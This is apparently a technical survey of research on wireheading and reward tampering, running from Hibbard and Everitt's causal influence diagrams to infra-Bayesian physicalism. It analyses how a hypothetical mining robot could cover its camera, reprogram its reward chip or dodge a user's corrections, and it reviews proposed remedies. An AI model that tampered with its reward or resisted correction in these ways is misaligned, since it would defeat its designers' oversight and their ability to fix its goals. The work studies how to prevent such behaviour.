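This answers the worry only in part, because the present model may be wrong. Hibbard concedes in the same note that an inaccurate model leads to failures much simpler than wireheading. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. A mining robot that had only ever seen the picture next to a full tray might infer that the picture produces diamonds, and hang it up for that reason. An observer could take this for wireheading, but further experience would tend to correct the robot's mistake, whereas a reward maximizer becomes more likely to cover the camera as it learns how the camera works.

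When the agent improves its model, its utility function also changes because it is computed from the model. The designer intends this, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the agent may calculate that removing the updates from its own program would better serve its present utility function. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes having one system learn a model by watching people interact with many simpler agents, without taking any actions itself, and having a separate agent act on that model.

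### Whether the agent would rewrite its goal

An agent that has no reason to fake its observations might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard argues that it would not. Suppose that each action also selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will follow from the next step on. The agent values a policy π by

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

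where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. If switching to another policy were strictly better, there would have to be some next observation after which that policy did strictly better than the present one. But the present policy picks the best combination of action and successor after every history, so no other policy can beat it.

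The proof assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. It applies to any utility function, model-based or not.

The assumption of strict improvement does a lot of the work. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard shows only that one of the best policies leaves itself alone. Others that score equally well might not. They compare three ways for an agent to evaluate its future:

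- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will stay in control whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident, with bad results.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how its rewritten self would behave.

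They prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. The theorem requires that neither the agent's beliefs about the environment nor its utilities depend on the modifications. A drawback is that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen utility function.

The theorem rules out changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that a chess-playing agent of this kind, whose utility is the reward it receives, would not rewrite its utility function but might still alter the chess program to send it a high reward.

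### Reward as evidence

In a companion paper on the agent's inputs, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that computing utility from the state of the world removes the incentive to wirehead. But they doubt that designers can write such a utility function by hand, especially if the agent's model is a neural network that nobody can read. Rewards are much easier to provide, so they keep the reward but treat it as evidence about an unknown utility function that the agent tries to maximize.

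In their setting the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state s, which includes the condition of the agent's sensors. An operator observes the state and sends a reward equal to its true utility, and the sensors may alter that number on the way. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B describes what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent receives reward r there, tampering included.
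- C describes what the operator wants. C(u) is the weight the agent gives to each candidate utility function u, and C(r | s) is the total weight of the candidates that assign r to state s.

When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that would have given a different number. The value of an action is the utility that the agent expects under these updated beliefs:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s).

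This change doesn't help on its own. Every candidate that survives has u(s) = r, so V(a) is the expected reward, and the agent still wireheads by manipulating its evidence. Suppose the mining robot gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the operator wants a diamond in the tray and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the operator wants the tray empty, and that covering the camera fixes its reward at 1. If it covers the camera, the tray stays empty. Only the second hypothesis fits an empty tray and a reward of 1, so the robot concludes that the operator wanted the tray empty, and the action is worth 1. Digging is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the robot covers the camera.

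### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's choices. It may take an action only if, for every state that could result and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

In words, the reward the agent expects to receive must match the reward it thinks the operator would send. Covering the camera fails this test because the robot is certain to receive a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that the operator would reward an empty tray. Digging passes if the camera works. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions or find out from the robot's model whether it believes someone has tampered with the camera.

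The theorem is that, for permitted actions, the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, by which C(u | s, r) equals C(u) · C(r | s, u) divided by C(r | s). The constraint lets the agent replace B(r | s) in the value formula with C(r | s), which cancels the denominator. Summing over r then leaves C(u), which does not depend on the reward. The agent therefore judges actions by their effect on the world and by its present beliefs about what the operator wants.

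The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. The constraint only rules out actions that would shift its beliefs in a direction it could predict. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you learn whether there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look.

An agent that instead maximized the shorter formula with no constraint would have a reason to prevent its own learning, because over many steps its goal would change as its beliefs about the operator changed.

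Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the reward sensor: working, inverted, stuck at the worst reward or stuck at the best. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the best reward. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with a working sensor.

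### What the theorem assumes

The two sets of beliefs have to agree whenever the sensors work properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few situations that are certainly free of tampering and solving for the weights C(u) that match the rewards the agent expects in them. Two well-chosen situations were enough in the simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions. They leave open whether this would work with a realistic number of candidates, or when the match is only approximate.

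At least one action also has to pass the test, which is very strict because it applies to every state with a probability above zero. If digging had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming the camera so that the reward was always 1, the robot would not be allowed to dig. A test that only had to hold on average might avoid this, but Everitt and Hutter do not prove the theorem for such a test.

They assume, too, that the agent tampers with its sensors only on purpose. The test looks at how probable each reward is, so it can miss tampering that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the mining robot gave its two hypotheses equal weight, an action that swapped rewards of 0 and 1 would pass, and the robot would learn the opposite of what the operator meant. According to the theorem it gains nothing by doing this, and the assumption is that it therefore won't. (One of their examples treats such a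 swap as permitted when the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. By their own definition it is not, because the swap exchanges the two probabilities.)

The candidate utility functions must also concern the world outside the sensors. The state includes the sensors, so "the reward that arrives" is itself a function of the state, and an agent that maximizes it will wirehead. Everitt and Hutter raise this objection to Hibbard's argument, which in their formal version holds only if utility ignores the condition of the sensors. The same candidate can also be a problem for their own agent. Like Demski's hypothesis about labels, it fits any evidence the agent could receive, so rewards can only eliminate its rivals. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its initial weight might be too small to matter. Their theorem doesn't establish whether that is enough, because it covers only one action and one reward, and the candidate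 would gain weight over a long series of them.

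## 2017 to 2021: Causal diagrams of reward tampering

By 2016, several designs aimed to remove an agent's reason to fake its inputs, but they were hard to compare because each had its own formalism and assumptions. Two papers by Tom Everitt and co-authors provided a common basis for comparison. The first, from 2017, is about what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are wrong. The second, from 2019, is about which parts of its reward machinery an agent has a reason to influence.

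### Rewards that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state of the world two rewards. The true reward R(s) measures what the designer wants in state s, and the observed reward R̂(s) is the number that reaches the agent. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. For the mining robot, C returns 1 whenever the picture covers the camera. They judge an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

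Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observed rewards. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and any gain in true reward in one is an equal loss in the other.

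In the mining robot's mirror world, the designer wants an empty tray, so the rewards for digging are false and the reward for covering the camera is correct.

| Action | True reward if the designer wants a diamond | True reward if the designer wants an empty tray |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 1 |

Either action risks a regret of 0.6. The robot's best option is to toss a coin, which limits its regret to 0.3 in both worlds.

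This is not very surprising, since unlimited corruption breaks any connection between the observed and true rewards. The next theorem is more surprising because its assumptions make the problem much easier. The designer guarantees that some states are free of corruption, only a few of the others are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, in some classes of worlds, an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states without a guarantee. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

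The agent visits every state and settles in the one that seems best on the evidence. But there is another world with the same observed rewards, in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the state that looked worst is really the best. Only two states have to be corrupt for this to happen. (A few very even-handed initial beliefs escape the theorem.)

Everitt and Hutter designed their 2016 agent, which also treats reward as evidence, to remove the incentive to tamper. An agent without that incentive can still spend all its time in the shower by mistake.

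### Evidence from somewhere else

A standard reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the state is corrupt, the agent has no other source to check that reward against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another.

Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and corruption can affect anything the agent hears while in a corrupt state. In both states, the agent hears that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be right. A standard agent would hear about each state only while in that state, so it could rule out only one of the four possibilities, that both reports are wrong.

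If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from reports it receives either in one state guaranteed not to be corrupt or in more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, it takes a majority vote, since at most q of them are false. As the agent learns the true rewards, its average regret falls to zero. For the mining robot, it would be enough for an operator at the base, where the instruments are certain to work, to tell it sometimes what a covered camera and an empty tray are worth.

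They compare three sources of such evidence. Careful human evaluations given to the agent in a safe place can satisfy the condition. So can stories, which an agent can hear almost anywhere and which can describe any situation. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mostly concern nearby states. In their example, an agent in one particular state always misreads a person's action as a wish to stay there. If the agent thinks misreading is less likely than such a wish, it stays forever, and nothing it could observe from the other state would correct it.

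When no second source is available, they suggest an agent that picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. They tested it in a grid of 25 squares, where one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and up to four good squares had a true reward of 0.9. With four good squares, the standard Q-learning algorithm earned an average true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the randomizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. The randomizing agent did worse when good squares were rare, and its results varied widely between runs because it chooses one square and stays there.

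This analysis doesn't settle what happens with a delusion box. The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes, but a delusion box lets the agent deceive itself about its state and choose the corruption function. The paper lists both cases as open questions.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues turn from what an agent can learn to what it has a reason to influence. They represent each agent design as a causal influence diagram. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent maximizes, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and a dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides.

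By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Because causes only work in the direction of the arrows, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path runs from a decision through X to a reward.

To draw the mining robot, it helps to give it a third option, which is to reprogram the chip that holds its reward function so that every image earns 1. The diagram then has a square for the action, a diamond for the reward, and circles for the tray, the lens, the image and the reward function that the chip will contain afterwards. Three paths lead from the square to the diamond:

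- action → tray → image → reward, which is how digging pays
- action → lens → image → reward, which is how the picture pays
- action → later reward function → reward, which is how reprogramming pays

Drilling also heats the drill, but no arrow leads from the drill's temperature to the reward, so the robot has no reason to control it.

The test can only rule instrumental goals out, because an arrow means that one thing may depend on another, not that it does. If the chip already gave a reward of 1 for every image, the third path would still exist, but the robot would gain nothing by using it.

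Some variables, such as a map of the mine, affect reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative, so it might want a better map but would not want a false one.

### Two kinds of tampering

The second and third paths correspond to the two problems that Everitt and colleagues distinguish. Reward function tampering changes the function itself or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes the relationship between the world and the inputs the function receives.

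They illustrate both in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In the first version, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can avoid the user. It can also flip the sign of either reward by standing on a certain square. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

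In the second version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which the paper compares to small pictures taped to the camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with fakes and then look at the goal area.

The two problems need different remedies because a reward function is a program. The agent can run it on any situation it imagines and can keep a copy of the current version. But to predict what its camera would show in an imagined mine, the agent must first work out what the mine would be like.

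### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The first remedy comes from Schmidhuber. At step k, a standard agent expects to receive R(Sₜ; Θₜ) at a later step t, where S is the state and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent instead scores the same future with its current reward function, as R(Sₜ; Θₖ). That function was fixed before the agent chose its action, so the causal diagram no longer contains the path action → later reward function → reward. The mining robot therefore gains nothing by reprogramming its chip. However, its actions can still affect its reward through the lens, so it still covers its camera.

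A longer path also survives, because a future reward function determines what the agent will do in the future:

action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward.

How the agent responds depends on how it predicts its own behavior. One type expects its future self to follow whatever reward function it has at that time. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. This is the realistic agent of 2016, which resists correction.

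The other type plans as if its present function would control all its later actions, which removes the longer path. This agent doesn't detour around the user, so the user corrects its function and it gathers diamonds. As a side effect, the agent is indifferent to changes in its function. It neither resists nor seeks correction, and it does nothing to protect its function from accidents. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

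The 2016 paper on self-modification treated much the same assumption as a defect, but here it lets the user stay in charge. Which type is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents or about having made a mistake in the reward function.

The results rest on missing arrows, and each of them is an assumption about the world:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
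- It carries no information about how the world works. If it does, an agent of the first type may tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It scores states of the world and ignores what the reward function is at the time.

The second type needs only the first and third assumptions.

### Learning that the agent cannot influence

An agent could also plan for corrections and welcome them if its own actions could not affect what it should expect to learn. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to meet this condition.

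In direct learning, the reward depends on what the user wants, which the agent never observes and cannot change. Feedback is only evidence of what the user wants, so the path action → feedback → reward function → reward disappears. The remaining paths from feedback to reward all pass through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid world, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible and ignores any source it knows to be untrustworthy.

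The alternative is to maximize the reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Suppose that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its real actions don't affect what would have happened under the fixed policy, so it cannot improve its score by manipulating the user.

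Both designs still give the agent a reason to seek information, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Either agent may also ignore a real correction. The direct learner does so if it judges the correction uninformative, and the other agent does so if the user would not have made the correction under the harmless policy.

Direct learning has a further problem, which goes back to the 2017 results. The agent has to know how feedback relates to what the user wants, but it cannot learn this from experience because it never observes what the user wants. The designer therefore has to supply the relationship, including how feedback looks after someone has tampered with it. The second design avoids this problem because an agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, but it needs accurate predictions about events that never happened. As a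 safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

### Rewards computed from histories and beliefs

These remedies all protect the reward function. For its inputs, Everitt and colleagues consider two others.

The first is a reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy does the task reliably, then a reward function exists that gives reward only as long as the agent follows that policy. In the second grid world, this function would reward an agent that moves up once, goes right and stops. This proves that a solution exists, but it has little practical use because a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

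The second is Hibbard's proposal, which in their terms feeds the agent's beliefs to the reward function instead of its observations. One might expect this to cut the path through the lens, but it does not. In the mining robot's new diagram, the image affects the belief and the belief determines the reward, so the path

action → lens → image → belief → reward

is still there. The graphical test therefore cannot rule out that the robot has a reason to cover its camera.

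The robot has no incentive to cover the lens if its reward equals its belief, because covering the lens does not change its average belief. After digging, the belief moves to 0 or 1 if the lens is clear and stays at 0.6 if it is covered, so the average is 0.6 in both cases. If the reward depends on the belief in some other way, covering the lens can change the average reward.

| The reward is | Dig | Dig and cover the camera | Only cover the camera |
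|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's belief that there is a diamond | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 if the belief is above 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the belief is above 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot does best to dig and then make sure it never finds out whether it succeeded, while with a threshold of 0.9 it does best to keep its camera clear. Everitt and colleagues accept belief-based rewards as a solution only if the reward function can accurately infer from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. A function that rewards a 60% chance of a diamond fails this condition. They also point out that rewarding the agent only when success is clear would encourage it to produce evidence.

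Their analysis does address the path through the predictive model, the part of the agent that turns observations into beliefs. A belief is stored as a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model. Under one model, (0.9, 0.1) might mean the tray is probably full, and under another that it is probably empty. If the model changes and the reward function does not, the agent may start pursuing the opposite of its former goal.

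Of the two types of agent, the one that anticipates the change has a reason to preserve its model, or to make sure its reward function changes to match, so it may resist further training. An agent that plans as if it would always use its present model has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues' most complete design combines this second type with present-function scoring. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for the resulting agent. The designer still has to choose a good reward function.

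### A catalogue of tampering, and some simulations

Majha and colleagues used the same kind of diagram to list the parts of itself that an agent might corrupt. The agent could overwrite its reward, observations or beliefs directly, or it could change the processes that produce them, which are the reward function, the camera and the routine that updates its beliefs.

Which of these would benefit the agent depends on how the designer computes the reward. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, Majha and colleagues find an incentive to corrupt only the reward and the reward function. If it depends on observations, the image and the camera also become targets, and if it depends on beliefs, the beliefs and the routine that updates them do too. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because observations guide the agent's later actions, so even an agent whose reward does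 not depend on them has a reason to make them more accurate.

The conclusion about beliefs differs from that of Everitt and colleagues because the two analyses assume different ways for the agent to score its future. An agent benefits from editing a belief if it scores what its memory will contain, but not if it scores the future with its present model, as Hibbard's agent does. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning could corrupt them at all.

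Their four simulations, described earlier, agree with the diagrams on the first four items of the list. The simulated agents knew the layout of their grid world from the start, except for the location of the real source of reward. The experiments therefore show that a reward maximizer takes an opportunity it knows about, but not whether it would discover one. They also do not test any of the remedies or the corruption of beliefs.

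Majha and colleagues define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if being able to affect its own parts changes its behavior. They concede that this definition may include some desirable cases, such as an agent that improves a badly designed camera.

### How later work refined the test

The graphical test has changed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) originally tested for variables that an agent would benefit from setting if it could. A variable met the test if a directed path led from it to the utility after removing arrows for information the agent had no use for.

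In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that this counts things an agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it had no way to cause the resignation, and the mining robot would have an incentive to increase the number of diamonds in the rock. Carey and colleagues therefore required the path to start at the agent's decision.

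In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues defined the current version, the instrumental control incentive. Let U be the utility the agent gets and U(X_d) the utility it would get if X alone took the value it would have had under decision d. There is an incentive to control X if the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ under every optimal policy. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

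The original mining robot, without the chip, shows that a diagram can allow an incentive the robot does not have. The robot maximizes its reward by covering the camera with a picture, which gives a reward of 1. If only the lens were changed to how it would have been after digging, the camera would show an empty tray and the reward would be 0, so the robot has an incentive to control the lens. If only the tray were changed in this way, the picture would still cover the camera and the reward would still be 1. The robot therefore has no incentive to control the tray, even though the tray is also on a path to the reward.

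Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that the designer has to know what causes what. This knowledge may be hard to do without, since Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. The definition of an incentive also leaves out side effects, so an agent can damage something it has no incentive to control.

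*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general remedy. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part were in the condition a default action would have left it in. If the lens is delicate and the default is to do nothing, the mining robot scores covering the lens as if the lens stayed clear. The camera would then show an empty tray, which is worth 0. Digging is still worth 0.6, so the robot digs.

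The robot would also be indifferent to drilling dust settling on the lens. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They say that several earlier remedies for reward tampering implicitly depend on this condition. The method also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone cannot in general reveal such effects more than one step ahead.

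*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops the idea by replacing an interest in influencing a variable with an intention to cause a particular outcome. This would distinguish a robot that wants a picture on its lens from one that wants the lens clean. *MONA* (2025) applies the path test to agents that maximize only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the present step. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, such an agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards. But it does have an incentive to control the present state and reward, so the one-step mining robot could still gain by covering its camera.

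In all of these diagrams, the decision node is separate from the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues list well-defined action and observation channels among their assumptions, and Majha and colleagues name the same assumption as a limitation. A real mining robot has no such boundary, because the processor that makes its decisions is also in the mine.

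## 2021 to 2025: A loss function over which computations the universe runs

The agents discussed so far choose their actions from outside the world they act on. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel remove this boundary. A physicalist agent begins with hypotheses about the universe as a whole, none of which labels any part of it as the agent. The agent finds itself by working out where the universe runs its own program, and its loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. (Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".)

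### Why Kosoy and Appel gave up the boundary

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations, and the laws of physics alone can't do this. The mining robot would also need a rule for which lump of matter is its camera and how that matter's state becomes an image. Kosoy and Appel call such additions bridge rules.

Their complaint is partly that bridge rules make hypotheses longer, but mostly that describing the world through observations makes the wrong things simple. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, and "every pixel is black" is a very short condition for an agent that describes the world in pixels. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change as soon as every pixel is black is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics, so AIXI gives it significant weight. But a towel thrown over a camera also makes every pixel black, and that should not make an agent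 doubt physics. In a physicalist hypothesis, a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, so the same exception takes a long description and gets little weight.

This matters for wireheading because an agent that expects strange effects from covering its camera may cover it to get those effects. The mining robot made this kind of mistake when it treated its picture as the cause of diamonds.

A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, whereas a physicalist hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or many. Hypotheses with no copies have little influence on the agent's choices, because its decisions would change nothing if those hypotheses were true.

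### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent uses. It treats every distribution in the set as possible, without ranking them, and judges an action by its worst expected loss under any of them.

Suppose the mining robot has a loss of 1 if it finds no diamond and 0 if it finds one. It knows that one seam yields a diamond with probability 0.5. For a second seam, it knows only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. The expected loss is 0.5 at the first seam and between 0.2 and 0.6 at the second, so the robot digs at the first, where the worst-case expected loss is lower. A Bayesian robot that spread its belief evenly over the range would expect a loss of 0.4 at the second seam and dig there.

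The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. The philosopher Isaac Levi called closed convex sets of this kind credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Infra-Bayesian beliefs are slightly more general. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes each member of the set as having an offset as well as a probabilistic part.

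In the physicalist theory, the offset takes the form of missing weight. A belief set consists of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their weights may sum to less than 1. Some later steps delete possibilities without rescaling the rest, and the missing weight counts as zero loss. A belief set also contains every smaller version of each of its members. If losses are never negative, these smaller versions cannot make the worst case worse, so for most purposes one can picture a set of ordinary distributions.

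A physicalist agent especially needs such sets because it is part of the universe it is trying to model. It cannot contain a complete model of something larger than itself, so its hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the universe. A set lets it specify some features of the world and leave the others open.

### Computational universes and manifest facts

The agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics. Kosoy and Appel take a finite set of programs, each with finitely many possible outputs. A computational universe y assigns one output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If there are two programs and each can output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which, just as most people don't know the hundredth digit of π.

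The physical side is a set Φ of physical states, each of which describes the whole universe. A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state, so it can express connections between the two. For example, if the mining robot lights a lamp whenever its image classifier outputs 1, the hypothesis gives no weight to pairs in which the classifier outputs 1 and the lamp is dark.

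The manifest facts are the facts about program outputs that the physical world encodes. Kosoy and Appel represent them by a subset α of Γ, which contains every computational universe that the physical world leaves open. For programs P and Q, with the output of P written first, some of the possibilities are:

| α | What the physical world encodes |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing about either output |
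| {10, 11} | P outputs 1 |
| {10} | P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0 |
| {00, 11} | The two outputs are equal, but not what they are |

A computation is realized if every member of α gives it the same output. In the second row only P is realized, and in the third row both P and Q are. The last row is an in-between case that Kosoy and Appel call entanglement. A smaller α means that the universe runs more computation.

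This is a very broad sense of "running" a program. Marcus Ogren gives the example of 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If α contains universes with different answers, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. Nobody can have worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

### Why the loss is not about physical states

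The agent's loss is a function L(y, α), where y is a member of α because the physical world cannot encode a false output. Physical states do not appear in the function, which may seem odd because the designer of a mining robot cares about a physical object.

This is because each hypothesis has its own set Φ. One might describe the mine in terms of rocks and trays, another in terms of atoms, and a third in terms of quantum fields. A loss function written for rocks and trays would be undefined for the other two. Hibbard meant his specifications to overcome the same difficulty.

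Kosoy and Appel consider requiring every hypothesis to include a translation from its states into a fixed vocabulary of things the designer values. They reject this because the translation would be another bridge rule. Once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, for example, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red.

Programs, by contrast, are the same in every hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel therefore take what they call a computationalist stance, which assigns value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. This is a philosophical commitment, and the mathematics that follows does not justify it. The designer also still has to specify which computations amount to a diamond in the tray.

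### The bridge transform

The agent has beliefs about computations and physics, but its loss depends on which computations are realized. The bridge transform, written Br, gets from one to the other. It turns a hypothesis Θ over pairs (y, x) into a set Br(Θ) of contributions over triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Support.** θ(y, α, x) is above zero only if y ∈ α.
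- **Swapping.** For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), and the sum runs over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

The support condition requires the true computational universe to be one the physical world leaves open. The swapping condition tests whether the physical world really does leave the other universes in α open. The test applies a rule s that replaces one computational universe with another, while holding the physical state and α fixed. It then deletes any weight for which the new universe is outside α, because there the physical world encodes a fact that the swap would contradict. For every such rule, the original hypothesis must allow what remains once α is ignored.

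If the physical world encodes nothing about a program's output, the output could have been different without any change in the physical world.

### One program and a faulty lamp

The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the program is the robot's image classifier, and the physical state is whether a lamp is lit. The wiring is poor, so the lamp is only a rough guide to the output. The robot is completely ignorant of the output, meaning that its belief set allows any probability that the output is 1.

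| Physical state | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp dark | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lamp lit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The program is unrealized when α = {0, 1}. Suppose the output is 0, and let u be the weight on a dark lamp with the program unrealized. The function s that turns every output into 1 moves all of u to output 1 with a dark lamp. The hypothesis gives that combination a probability of at most 0.3, so u is at most 0.3. By the same reasoning, the weight on a lit lamp with the program unrealized is at most 0.1. The program is therefore unrealized with probability at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The same limit holds if the output is 1.

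Kosoy and Appel prove this for any pair of distributions. The limit is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ · (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6.

If the lamp had the same probabilities for both outputs, the distance would be 0 and the program might not be running. If the lamp always matched the output, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

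The 0.4 is only an upper limit. The transform never rules out that a program is running, because a more detailed description of the world might include traces of its output that the present one omits. Suppose the program is the robot's own choice between digging and covering its camera, and the physical state records only whether the tray contains a diamond. Digging gives a full tray with probability 0.6 and covering the camera never does, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.6 and the choice is unrealized with probability at most 0.4. If the physical state also records whether a picture covers the lens, the distributions no longer overlap and the limit falls to 0.

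Kosoy and Appel prove in general that the transform never introduces a possibility it had previously excluded, either when an agent narrows its hypothesis by discarding some members of the set or when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the physical world. They regard this compatibility with refinement as important for learning.

Averaging hypotheses can have the opposite effect and hide a program that is realized under each of them. Suppose the lamp lights when the program outputs 1 in one theory, and when it outputs 0 in another. The program is realized under either theory, but if the agent merges the two in equal parts, the lamp is lit with probability 0.5 whatever the output, so it no longer encodes the output. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and only then average the results.

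### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The agent in the lamp example left the probability of each output open. If it had been certain that the output was 0, its hypothesis would have given no weight to an output of 1. The swap that turns 0 into 1 would then have moved any unrealized weight to an output that the hypothesis gave no weight, so the unrealized weight would have to be zero. The program would therefore count as running even if the lamp were connected to nothing.

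An agent that gave each output a probability of exactly 0.5 would have much the same problem. The swap would add weight to one output, but that output already has the full 0.5 that the hypothesis allows. The program therefore counts as realized under any contribution that keeps its full weight of 1. Contributions with missing weight can still put some weight on the program being unrealized, up to 0.2 in the lamp example. The same applies to every program at once, so almost everything counts as running under an ordinary Bayesian belief.

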